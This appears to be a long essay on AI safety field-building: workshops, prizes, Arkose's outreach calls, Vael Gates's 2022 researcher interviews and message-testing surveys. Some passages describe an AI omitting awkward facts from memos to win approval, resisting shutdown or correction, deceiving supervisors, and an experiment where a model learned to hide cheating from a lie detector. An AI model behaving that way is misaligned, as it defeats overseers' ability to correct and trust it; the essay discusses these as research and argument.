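The organisers offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who explained how their work related to x-risk. The explanation could go in an appendix, but it had to engage with existing arguments about the risk or about ways to reduce it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) is a guide to this kind of analysis. It acknowledges that many people think the risk improbable, with some estimates below 10% over the next century, and criticises the safety literature for lacking "a grounded discussion of risk".

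Offering a share of $50,000 for appendices about x-risk is a clever way to get researchers to consider the argument. An author who would never read a forum post about extinction might read several to compete for the money, and writing an appendix takes more thought than listening to a talk. A good appendix shows that its author understood the argument, but they may not have believed it. Authors had also often finished the paper before they started writing about x-risk. A prize for the best explanation also gives them a reason to exaggerate how much their work matters.

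Prize money can also disappear. Fortune (2022) reported that the FTX Future Fund had pledged $160 million to causes that included a lot of AI safety research and prizes at conferences such as NeurIPS. The fund belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November, a few weeks before the workshop. Anyone who moves into a field because of one donor's money risks losing that funding, and the organisers may not mention this.

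A social is much simpler than a workshop. *ML Safety NeurIPS Social* (Krueger, Lummis and Clymer, 2022) invited anyone "interested in or working on" safety to a room at the conference, suggested topics such as interpretability and AI governance, and recommended an app for arranging one-to-one meetings. Nobody had to submit a paper. The budget was about $5,200, compared with $110,000 for the workshop, and the Center for AI Safety later estimated that the social did far more good per dollar. A separate unconference, where participants choose the sessions, ran near the convention centre that week. It was free, but people had to apply and there were only 100 places.

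The organisers of a prize competition choose the problem. The Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS 2022 offered $50,000 for finding and analysing Trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a neural network that appear only under certain conditions. Contestants have to work on the organisers' problem, whereas workshop authors can submit something they would have written anyway. Some contestants will stop working on the problem when the contest ends.

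A later competition, SafeBench, was meant to make the effect last by rewarding new benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. With money from Schmidt Sciences, the Center for AI Safety offered $250,000 and gave $50,000 to each of three winners and smaller prizes to five others. A prize funds only one paper unless other researchers adopt the benchmark and spend their own time and money trying to improve their results on it.

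### Safety among the NeurIPS 2026 workshops

NeurIPS will hold 102 workshops between 11 and 13 December 2026. Only three on the official preliminary list have "safety" or "alignment" in their titles: "The Third Workshop on Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond", "Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems" and "Workshop on Child Safety in AI". Judging by its title, the last is about a different problem from the one that concerns AI safety organisations.

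A looser rule, which counts titles containing a word that begins with "safe", "align", "interpret" or "secur", gives ten workshops. The extra seven include workshops on interpretability and on the security of language models, which safety researchers would attend, but also one on secure quantum machine learning. Both rules miss workshops with titles such as "Who Verifies the Agents?", which may cover much the same topics.

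The selection committee deliberately balanced research areas, so the low number of accepted workshops, three out of 102, doesn't closely reflect interest in the subject, which Saphra calls very hot among students. Safety researchers also need a workshop less now that the main conferences publish so many of their papers. The 2022 workshop gave people a place to present work on a subject that the conference barely recognised. By 2026 some of that work had moved to workshops on agents, evaluation and interpretability, where a newcomer might hear nothing about extinction.

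### FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops

The closest successors to the Puerto Rico conference are the Alignment Workshops run by FAR.AI, a non-profit that began in 2022. Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and two universities helped to organise the first workshop, in San Francisco in February 2023. Sutskever opened it with a talk on confronting the possibility of AI as capable as people. *Converging technical expertise to tackle AI Alignment*, by FAR.AI, lists eight workshops up to July 2026. Five took place just before a major ML conference in the same city, where many researchers were already planning to go.

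| Date | Place | Major conference nearby | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | San Francisco | None | 80 |
| December 2023 | New Orleans | NeurIPS | 149 |
| July 2024 | Vienna | ICML | 129 |
| October 2024 | Santa Cruz | None | – |
| April 2025 | Singapore | ICLR | – |
| December 2025 | San Diego | NeurIPS | Over 300 |
| March 2026 | London | None | More than 200 |
| July 2026 | Seoul | ICML | Nearly 200 |

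These meetings are small compared with the conferences. The Seoul workshop had nearly 200 attendees, equivalent to about 1% of the 20,456 people ICML counted in the city on its opening day. The format still follows the Puerto Rico meeting in part, since the event page for the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* makes "off the record" the default. However, FAR.AI publishes recordings of many talks, so people who weren't invited can watch them.

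The talks have become more technical. According to the *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (2024), the first session in New Orleans introduced the problems of alignment, and Gleave traced the idea of human-level AI from Alan Turing to the present. The opening panel in Seoul assumed that the audience cared about safety, and it discussed why AI systems remain unreliable (*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, 2026). Chris Cundy of FAR.AI presented experiments in which developers penalise a model during training whenever a lie detector flags it. Increasing the penalty mostly taught the model to hide its cheating better, although some settings produced honest work. ICML gave the paper an honourable mention among its outstanding papers, so FAR.AI is now also winning recognition from the ML researchers it invites to hear about safety.

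The workshops introduce researchers to funders and potential employers as well as to ideas. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) included a panel of leading funders of alignment research and another with safety leads from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A professor considering a change of direction may find talking to a funder more useful than hearing another argument for the change.

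### Governments and the Singapore Consensus

Governments have started to hold scientific meetings of their own. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore during ICLR to agree on priorities for safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) sets out these priorities. A planning committee of eight, including Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, wrote a draft before the meeting, sent it to all participants and revised it over several rounds of comments. They drew on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science that Bengio chairs and 33 governments back.

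"The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities" sorts technical research into assessing risks, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. It leaves out policy research. It also argues that rival companies and countries could share some safety work without losing much, as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety.

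Ten years after Puerto Rico, Tegmark and Russell again helped write a list of research priorities. Steinhardt and Mallah, who had also been at the earlier meeting, contributed too. The main change was in who else took part. Officials from Singapore helped coordinate the writing, and staff from the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes contributed, as did researchers from Tsinghua University, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Such a list can guide public funding, which reaches many more researchers than a charity's grants. But repeated rounds of comment tend to remove anything that participants strongly dispute, so the document is better evidence of what they could all accept than of what any of them thought most urgent.

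South Korea's science ministry held the two-day *Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security* in July 2026, starting the day after FAR.AI's workshop. The event listing describes the forum as the second international conference of the country's AI Safety Institute and names Google, Microsoft and the Future of Life Institute among its partners. The forum covered standards, and its second day included hands-on red-teaming, in which visitors could try to break a model.

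### Who attends

FAR.AI selects its guests partly for their interest in alignment. *My First AI Safety Workshop* (kyungeunlim, 2026) reports that the application for the London workshop asked about previous experience, reasons for coming and the people an applicant wanted to meet. The writer, a newcomer who had worked in physics and industrial ML, had already joined a safety fellowship that, by this account, accepts fewer than 1% of applicants. Only about 15% of the fellows who applied to the workshop received an invitation.

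The workshop clearly helped an existing safety project, which studied whether a model has really lost dangerous knowledge or merely stopped revealing it. The writer had three or four arranged meetings a day about the project. Two people independently recommended the same expert, who gave detailed criticism, and another researcher suggested a collaboration. But a computer-vision professor with no interest in the subject would probably not have filled in the form.

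Many of the speakers are regulars. Stephen Casper of MIT, one of the coordinators of the Singapore document, appeared at San Diego, London and Seoul. Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation, spoke at New Orleans, San Diego and the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). The audience may change more than the speakers do, but FAR.AI's accounts of these events don't include the share of first-time attendees. The evening party at New Orleans drew more than 500 guests, over three times the number at the workshop, and was probably a better place to find people who were merely curious.

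Some meetings are for people already interested in AI safety. Wache (2023), in *AI Safety Europe Retreat 2023 Retrospective*, reports that all 67 people at a retreat in Berlin either worked on AI safety or intended to, and that about half were students. The retreat was field-building, so it would be unfair to judge it by how many sceptics it converted. The organisers of Technical AI Safety 2024, a conference in Japan, instead aimed to introduce the field to Japanese researchers who were new to it, and concluded from a survey of attendees that they had succeeded.

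Surveys after these events mostly ask whether people enjoyed them and learned something. At an Australian unconference, 20 of the 41 attendees answered the questionnaire, and between 75% and 90% of them (15 to 18 people) agreed that the event had been respectful and inclusive. If everyone who didn't respond had disagreed, only 37% to 44% of all attendees would have agreed, though there is no particular reason to suspect that.

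Follow-ups on what people did next are more informative. Some time after one retreat, 13 participants told the organisers that they had a better picture of the field, and six felt more motivated. Four had started field-building projects, and one had changed focus within their area of work.

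## One-to-one conversations with researchers

A computer-vision professor who would never apply to an alignment workshop might still answer an email and talk for half an hour. The caller can start from what the researcher already believes, answer objections as they come up and suggest projects close to the researcher's own field. The work is slow because each call reaches only one person. Vael Gates started the two best-documented attempts. Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022 as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, and later founded Arkose, a non-profit that held calls with 311 machine-learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025 and then closed for lack of money.

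### From a list of authors to a call

Arkose picked out researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR who it thought were most likely to benefit from a call. Each week, it emailed 200 to 500 people from its database, inviting them to book one. It barely personalised the emails, making only small changes for people in universities or in industry. About 2.3% responded.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the number of calls. Even at 200 emails a week, Arkose would have sent 16,000 emails over about 80 weeks of invitations and received nearly 370 responses, yet only 179 of the 311 calls came from cold email. Either about half the people who responded never had a call, or Arkose sent fewer emails for much of the period.

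Arkose judged that 46% of the people it reached by cold email had no prior knowledge of AI safety and that another 25% had heard only vague arguments. If the 46% figure held for all 179 of them, Arkose introduced about 80 people to the subject. The other 132 people applied on their own or were referred by organisations such as MATS and 80,000 Hours, and they generally knew more about safety.

Calls lasted 37 minutes on average and ranged from 10 to 79. With a newcomer, the caller first explained why some people worry about large-scale risks from AI, then described safety research that overlapped with the person's own work, and then went through ways to get involved, such as jobs, grants and training. Academics with secure posts don't necessarily want career coaching, so Arkose often stressed that safety is a serious field whose papers appear at top conferences and whose projects can get funding.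 With professors, it often mentioned particular grants that were open.

Only 4% of people had a second or third call, so any further help had to come in other ways. Arkose kept public lists of key papers and opportunities, and a database of safety researchers that showed which professors were looking for students. Arkose could also introduce people to 41 experts. Fourteen people gave feedback on an introduction after six weeks. Nine had spoken to the expert, and all nine found the conversation valuable, according to Arkose. Over the whole period, 114 people set goals for their next steps, and Arkose checked in with them later.

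### The 2022 interviews

Gates's earlier project was a paid research interview. The invitation followed the usual form for an academic survey and gave sample questions about the benefits and risks of AI. Gates later explained in a forum comment that it did not mention AI safety, which kept it from attracting only people who already cared about the subject.

*Interviews*, an archived page about the project, describes 92 of the 97 interviewees as randomly selected from NeurIPS or ICML 2021 submissions. The other five came through recommendations. Only the invitations could have been random, because researchers chose whether to reply. Gates remembered a response rate that was usually below 5%, so 92 interviews would have taken more than 1,800 emails. Gates thought the people who replied tended to be friendly, sociable people with spare time who wanted to help, talk about their work or earn the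 money. Doctoral students were the largest group, with 38 of the 97.

The interviews took place over Zoom between 2 February and 4 March 2022 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates (2022) described the usual order of questions in *Risks from Advanced AI (June 2022)*. Gates first asked what excited and worried the researcher about AI, and then what the world would look like in at least 50 years, which most researchers had never thought about. Gates next asked whether and when anyone would build AI general enough to do a job such as running a company, and then presented two arguments for concern.

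The first argument is that highly intelligent systems will not pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates asked the researcher to imagine telling an AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Somebody has to turn that instruction into a mathematical objective, and researchers do not know how to express human values that way.

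The second argument, which relies on the idea of convergent instrumental values, is that such a system would have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited. Suppose the AI chief executive needs human approval for its plans, and people read only a one-page memo about each. Leaving awkward facts out of the memo would help it get approval. The two arguments are more worrying together because engineers normally fix a faulty product after seeing it fail, and they might not be able to fix a system that resisted correction.

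### What the researchers objected to

Of the 95 people who gave a view on the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation. For the second argument, 55 of 91 did. This is a loose measure of agreement, because it includes anyone who accepted the argument even briefly. At least 18 of the 55 who called the first argument valid also called it invalid in the same conversation. One person did most of the coding and Gates checked only part of it, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the list of objections.

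Some researchers expected engineers to solve alignment in the ordinary course of building AI. Others said that:

- people have alignment problems too, and society copes with them
- developers would test a system and add safeguards before releasing it
- designers would not choose an objective that caused the problem
- alignment does not have to be perfect

The most common replies to the second argument were that designers would avoid creating such incentives and that people or other AI systems would supervise the machine.

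Gates answered many of these objections during the interviews. Gates granted that people have conflicting values, but argued that most individuals have little power and that people share a biology and much of their culture, whereas an AI system's values could be far stranger. Gates thought supervision would help, but that a system that reasons better than its supervisors might deceive them. Gates had more sympathy for researchers who said that nobody can predict how future systems will fail until those systems are closer.

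The disagreement about testing depends heavily on the second argument. A system that wants to stay switched on has a reason to become deceptively aligned, and tests would then reveal little. Someone who rejects the second argument can therefore reasonably expect testing to deal with the problem raised by the first. More examples of badly chosen objectives probably won't do much to persuade that researcher, but evidence that a model behaves differently when observed might.

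Seventeen people worried more about misuse of AI than about misaligned AI, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period, which may have influenced some answers. Another 22% said that humanity would never build the kind of AI Gates described, most often because they couldn't see current progress leading to it. The interviews ended almost nine months before ChatGPT came out, and that objection is probably much less common now.

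### Who answered, and what changed

Gates did not ask every researcher every question. To avoid frustrating people who thought advanced AI would never happen, or who had rejected the arguments, Gates was less likely to ask them whether they would work on alignment. Gates also tended not to ask people who seemed unpersuaded whether the interview had changed their mind. Gates asked both questions more often in later interviews.

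On 29 July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 people yes-or-no questions about lasting effects on their beliefs and new actions at work. The email first asked for permission to share their transcripts, and it did not go to the other 11, who had agreed to share theirs from the start. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) reports that 82 people replied.

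| Result | Number | Share of those with an answer | Share of all 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially interested in alignment work | 13 | 24% of 55 | 13% |
| Changed their mind on something during the interview | 24 | 41% of 58 | 25% |
| Reported a lasting effect on their beliefs | 42 | 51% of 82 | 43% |
| Reported a new action at work | 12 | 15% of 82 | 12% |

The last column counts everyone without an answer as a "no", so it gives the lowest possible share. For the first two rows, the true share is probably closer to that figure, since Gates skipped the people who seemed least likely to say yes. The follow-up percentages are more reliable, because 95% of people replied and the four who didn't could hardly change the results. However, the low response to the original invitation still limits how far they apply to other researchers.

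Gates's question about lasting effects on beliefs did not specify a direction, so a person who came away more sceptical could truthfully have answered yes. Among the follow-up respondents, 45% of those who had accepted the first argument reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of everyone else. Some of the sceptics may have changed their minds later or enjoyed thinking about the problem, but the 51% is not a measure of how many people Gates persuaded.

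The 15% is closer to what outreach is for, but "new action" could mean anything from starting a project to mentioning the subject to a colleague. None of the 13 people who had expressed an interest in alignment work later reported one. This looks damning, but 11 of them answered the question, and if each had a 15% chance of acting, the chance that none would is

$$0.85^{11} \approx 0.17$$

So the result could easily be bad luck, but it is still a good reason not to count expressions of interest as recruits. Nearly all 13 had said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Gates concluded that researchers want concrete problems related to their existing work, since few can abandon it.

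Whether people said they had changed their mind was a better guide to lasting effects. Among the 50 who answered both questions, the correlation between a change of mind in the interview and a lasting effect months later was 0.49, on a scale from −1 to 1. Nobody who said they had not changed their mind later reported a new action. This suggests that people's immediate reaction was more than politeness, though both answers are self-reports to the same interviewer. Respondents also had to separate the effect of the interview from everything else that had happened before the follow-up, including the release of a wave of striking new AI models in April and May 2022. There was no uninterviewed group for comparison.

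### Finding other people to make the calls

In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates (2022) thought the interviewer mattered a great deal and compared the conversations to therapy, where the relationship itself affects how open a person is to change, whatever the quality of the arguments. Gates thought that being friendly, knowing about both AI and safety, and having a Stanford post had probably all helped. Established researchers have more developed views than students and need a longer conversation before they revise them.

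The interviews were difficult to hand over to anyone else. Gates set up the AI Safety Field Building Hub in July 2022 with money from the FTX Future Fund, partly to train other interviewers. A few candidates looked promising, but the effort produced no firm results, according to *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (Gates, 2023). The hub also piloted a set of safety readings, which are easier to give to large numbers of people. It closed when the FTX money ran out, without a formal assessment of its impact, and Gates planned to start again under the name Arkose.

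Arkose found a second caller in Victoria Brook, who became executive director in mid-2024. She had a background in medicine and neuroscience and had then worked in small safety organisations. Among people who gave feedback, 76% said that a call with Brook had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, compared with 79% for Gates. Only 38 people had rated Brook's calls, so the feedback could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. Still, there was no sign of a sharp drop, which is encouraging for anyone who worried that the method depended on Gates.

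### How many people the calls helped

Over its whole existence, Arkose reported that 78% of people who gave feedback said their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% gave feedback. That is about 162 of the 311 people, of whom about 126 said yes. The other 149 said nothing, and they may differ from the people who answered. If a share $s$ of them would have said yes, the true proportion is

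$$\frac{126 + 149s}{311}$$

The true proportion could be anywhere from 41%, if no non-respondents would have said yes, to 88%, if all of them would have. The reported 78% is right only if non-respondents would have said yes at the same rate as respondents, and people who found a call useless were probably less inclined to fill in a form about it. If non-respondents were half as likely to say yes, the proportion would be 59%. Even 41% would be a good result for a single 37-minute call, as long as respondents meant something substantial by "accelerated".

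There is less reason to be confident that the calls changed what people did. Arkose's *Organizational Updates & Ways to Get Involved* explains that the form asked people how much they thought the call would change their involvement. They answered immediately after the call, so their answers were forecasts. Those forecasts may be too high, because most people feel optimistic about their plans just after discussing them with a friendly person for half an hour.

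In that early count of 86 responses, 61.6% expected an acceleration of up to three months, 13.9% expected three to twelve months, and 3.5% (three people) expected a significant change of trajectory. In a later count of 115 responses, 42 people chose one to three months, the most common answer.

An acceleration of two months means that someone who would have started safety research in March starts in January. If all 42 people did this and worked full time, the field would gain 84 months (seven years) of research, but it would gain only about eight months if a tenth of them ever started. Some may have meant only that they would read a few papers sooner. The question is also hard for newcomers to answer, because a person who had never heard of AI safety had no planned starting date to bring forward. For such a person, the call could have made no difference or led to an entire career in the field.

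Arkose sent another form six months after each call, which gives better evidence of what people did. After 223 calls, it had received only 12 replies, though many people had spoken to Arkose too recently to get the form. Five respondents said they had applied for jobs because of the call, and three said they had done research that they would not otherwise have done. Twelve replies are too few to estimate how often calls had these effects. Arkose later said that privacy made it hard to publish individual successes, so outsiders can't check what the three projects were.

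### Why Arkose closed

In mid-2023, Arkose received $683,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and expected the money to last until May or June 2025. It later received another $10,000 from the same fund. When it applied for more, it estimated that another year would cost about $1,000 per call. Dividing the two earlier grants by 311 calls gives about $2,200 per call, though that money also paid for setting up the organisation and its website.

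In its last year, Arkose applied to all the major funders interested in AI safety field-building and to several smaller ones. In its final appeal it asked for at least $200,000 and said that several funders had described it as close to their bar for funding. After the closure was announced, a reader asked why funders had refused when the survey results were so positive. Arkose replied that it had received very little feedback, and often none. It suggested that funders might worry that a poor call would make senior researchers less interested in safety, but added that "this is just a guess".

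The worry would have some basis. Gates had warned that experienced researchers have status hierarchies that outsiders don't see, that most people would be a poor fit for this kind of outreach, and that nobody should attempt it without consulting others. Arkose acknowledged that a few people had found its calls actively unhelpful. But the guess does not explain why a funder would judge the project nearly good enough, and Arkose's application contains at least three other possible reasons.

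One concern was that Arkose might run out of people to contact. The response rate to cold emails fell from 2.9% under Gates to 1.7% under Brook. Arkose thought this was partly because it had emailed the most promising people first, and partly because Brook worked on British time while many researchers were in the United States. Another concern was that a mid-career change of direction might be too much to expect after one call. The third was that AI safety might not be short of researchers. Many of the jobs Arkose recommended were already very competitive, and a field with too few jobs gains little from more applicants unless they are unusually good or, like professors, already have a salary.

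Money was available for field-building. Asya, a member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the team spent more than $150 million in 2025. Arkose's minimum request was about 0.13% of that. The team funded organisations such as MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours, as well as FAR.AI's events. Its evidence on what changes careers came from surveys in 2020 and 2023, before Arkose had done much, so the surveys could hardly have counted in Arkose's favour. Arkose's closure shows that funders preferred other projects, but it is weak evidence about whether the calls worked.

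No organisation appears to have taken over the cold-email programme. Gates moved to FAR.AI in 2024 and in January 2026 founded Humans in Control, which organises volunteers across party lines to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 US election. The group considers a lack of political will the main obstacle to such safeguards (Humans in Control, 2026). Private meetings with researchers continue at FAR.AI's workshops, but mostly for people who have already applied to attend.

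## Which messages persuade, and which repel

In the 2022 interviews, Gates presented roughly the same two arguments to everyone, so the results couldn't show whether researchers would have responded better to a different presentation. Later that year, Gates and Collin Burns, then a machine-learning doctoral student, ran a small pilot study comparing eight introductions to AI risk. It is probably still the most direct test of which messages ML researchers like.

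### Eight introductions to AI risk

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) describes a study in which about 28 researchers, randomly selected from those with papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, read or watched eight pieces on AI safety. They rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it. Five of the pieces were by AI researchers: Jacob Steinhardt, Sam Bowman, John Schulman, Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano. Another was a talk by Gates about the interviews. The other two were an essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by Joe Carlsmith, who both worked at Open Philanthropy.

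The table gives each piece's rank, with an equals sign for rough ties. The published ranking for agreement leaves out Christiano's talk.

| Author and subject | Place in reading order | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, how future AI may differ from today's | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates, what researchers think about AI risk | 7 | 2 | 2= | 2 |
| Bowman, why language researchers should engage with safety | 2 | 3= | 2= | 3 |
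| Schulman, common arguments about alignment | 8 | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Russell, myths about AI risk | 1 | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Christiano, current alignment research | 6 | 6= | – | 4= |
| Cotra, why alignment could be hard | 5 | 6= | 6= | 4= |
| Carlsmith, existential risk from power-seeking AI | 4 | 8 | 6= | 8 |

In written comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and to hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on existential risk or fear. Gates and Burns thought highly of the pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, which were popular among effective altruists, but concluded that ML researchers needed different material. They recommended short technical primers and lists of problems that ML researchers could start on immediately.

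The study is too small to support the finer distinctions in the ranking. Steinhardt's mean score for liking was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. A reader of the study worked out how unusual that gap would be if researchers in general liked the two pieces equally:

$$t = \frac{5.7 - 5.4}{\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2}} \approx 1.06$$

A gap of at least 0.3 points would turn up by chance about 29% of the time. This calculation treats the two sets of ratings as coming from different people. The same people rated both pieces, so comparing each person's two scores would have been a better test, but it probably wouldn't make the gap worth acting on. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is more believable, particularly because Carlsmith's piece came last or joint last on all three questions.

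Everyone also received the pieces in the same order. The three least-liked pieces came fourth, fifth and sixth, directly after Steinhardt's, and the comparison may have lowered their scores. Tiredness alone doesn't explain those scores, because Gates's and Schulman's pieces came later and scored higher. Randomising the order would have dealt with the problem.

The authors' names were visible, so the ratings mix opinions of each piece with opinions of its author. The same argument may seem deep from a respected ML researcher but speculative from a stranger. Participants probably also knew that Gates, who was running the study and hadn't yet paid them, had given one of the talks. The material took about three and a half hours, which would have put off most of the people who are hardest to reach.

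The most serious limitation is that nobody asked participants whether a piece had changed their mind. Steinhardt's opening posts say little about existential risk or alignment, so a reader could agree with nearly all of them and carry on as before. Gates's talk, by contrast, deals with alignment and existential risk throughout and was still the second most liked piece. It discusses objections from researchers much like the audience, which suggests that people will listen to an alarming argument if the speaker takes their doubts seriously.

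### Explaining instead of convincing

Marius Hobbhahn, who later ran Apollo Research, reached similar conclusions after discussing AI safety with 100 to 200 academics, mostly doctoral students, while he was a student in Tübingen, Germany. The count includes poster sessions, group meetings and short chats. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), he advises beginning with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of seeing inside a model or of controlling it.

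In one version of the pitch, Hobbhahn asked people to consider how good GPT-3 was, how quickly language models were improving, and what might go wrong in ten years if nobody understood a similar system. That was usually enough to convince them that someone should work on the problem. When Hobbhahn started with extinction, people were less likely to take the subject seriously. They couldn't picture how AI would cause it, and suspected the speaker of wanting attention. Hobbhahn sympathised, and would be just as doubtful of someone who said nuclear power plants were going to wipe out civilisation.

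Many listeners thought AI safety meant fairness, medical AI or self-driving cars. They found deliberate misuse, such as government surveillance, far more plausible than a system with unintended harmful side effects. They tended not to take blog posts seriously but would read papers, including ones that hadn't been peer reviewed.

Hobbhahn first tried to convince people to work on safety, and later settled for explaining why some people do. Trying to convince them made most conversations feel like failures, since few people change their careers after one conversation, and it made Hobbhahn less willing to consider criticism. Even people who agreed that the problem was very serious rarely changed what they did. Showing people a route from their existing research into safety helped most. For example, researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, could move to designing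 better rewards.

These are one person's impressions, with no record of what each academic believed before or after the conversations. Hobbhahn found the conversations much easier than three years earlier, but in that time both AI and the pitch had improved, and Hobbhahn had become a doctoral student, whom other academics were more willing to trust. Professors seemed the most dismissive, though Hobbhahn spoke to only a handful.

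Cotra's essay did poorly in the pilot, but Hobbhahn found that detailed explanations of how deep learning could go wrong, in the style of Cotra or the researcher Richard Ngo, usually worked well. A listener can interrupt a fellow ML student to ask what a term means or why a step follows, which a reader can't do with an essay. If that explains the difference, organisers may be able to keep Cotra's argument if they find the right person to present it.

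The best framing may also depend on the listener's politics. In a reply to Hobbhahn, an academic who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 faculty members reported that those on the left responded more to algorithmic bias and concentrated power, and libertarians to censorship and military misuse. The academic also found conservatives often surprisingly receptive to arguments about extinction.

### Unfamiliar concepts and unconcerned researchers

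If so many researchers misunderstand what AI safety is, they may be unconcerned because they don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about 10% of the 1,090 contacted. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

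Respondents knew much less about safety concepts than about ordinary machine learning. The table shows how many had never heard of each concept or knew it only by name.

| Concept | Meaning | Little or no familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Making AI pursue what people intend | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems more capable than their supervisors | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of very different goals to lead to the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
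| Coherent extrapolated volition | Building AI to do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

In Field's survey, respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more worried about catastrophic risks. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate these risks (correlation −0.23). Among respondents who knew scalable oversight fairly well or better, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

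That doesn't follow from the correlation, which is weak (familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers). The 15% is only three or four people. More importantly, people who are already worried about AI have a reason to read about it, so concern could easily lead to familiarity.

The way Field recruited the sample could also have produced much of the correlation. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship, the Cambridge programme that supported the survey. Its fellows presumably applied because they were worried, and then learned the vocabulary. A small group like this can create a correlation across the whole sample even if familiarity makes no difference to anyone else. If the group is a share $p$ of the sample, differs from the rest by $\Delta_f$ in familiarity and $\Delta_c$ in its answers about risk, and the overall standard deviations are $s_f$ and $s_c$,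 then

$$r = p(1-p)\,\frac{\Delta_f\,\Delta_c}{s_f\,s_c}$$

On the five-point scale, safety researchers scored about 1.8 points below academics and industry staff on whether people overstate the risks, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. If they were also two points more familiar with instrumental convergence, with a standard deviation of 1.3, the correlation would be about −0.19, close to the −0.23 that Field found. The two familiarity figures are invented but realistic enough that Field's result would be unsurprising even if teaching people the concept does not change their views.

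People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Half the respondents (51%) agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence".

Field's survey included a small experiment that gives more direct evidence about cause. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages: Russell on alignment, a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy about several technologies, a vivid account of near-term AI by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the data didn't establish an effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per passage. Comparing final answers between groups that small would reliably detect only a difference of about one point out of five, so the experiment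 could have missed a modest effect.

The answers also show that agreement with a mild statement can mean little. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. Unless very different people answered the two questions, at least 20% held both views.

### The mild message and the stark one

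Safety organisations were discussing how mild their message should be long before the pilot. Steinhardt and Muehlhauser (2014) debated this in a conversation about MIRI's strategy. Steinhardt suggested telling researchers that society increasingly relies on autonomous systems, that badly engineered ones cause harm, and that somebody therefore needs to prevent unacceptable software errors. Muehlhauser had drafted something similar under the title "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people disliked it because they expected researchers to respond by choosing to "work on things that are barely valuable at all".

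The best argument for the mild message is that researchers can do useful work without accepting every premise about superintelligence. Steinhardt rejected several of MIRI's views and still thought long-term safety was very important. He expected researchers to respond to a clearly identified next difficulty and a way to measure progress on it. They could begin with current systems and move gradually to harder ones. This also fits how academics choose projects, since they need results they can publish within a year or two.

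Muehlhauser's reply drew on MIRI's research workshops. In 2013 MIRI had been encouraged when mathematicians engaged with its problems without sharing its views. By January 2014, however, it had found that people who treated a problem as an interesting logic puzzle could work all day on something closely related to MIRI's question without contributing to it. People who asked how an AI system would use the answer had made by far the most progress. If that is generally true, researchers need to understand the safety concern to choose the right problem, and a message that leaves it out will recruit people who don't understand it.

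Honesty is another argument for the stark message. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone, but talks only about software reliability, is hiding the main reason for the conversation. A researcher who finds out later may feel tricked. Some people in the safety community also object to choosing arguments for their appeal, because the same method would work just as well for a false conclusion. Others think it is fair to start with ideas the listener can readily accept, provided the speaker says nothing untrue and leaves the listener free to decide.

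The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has an extremely stark message. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about the book. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes and then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

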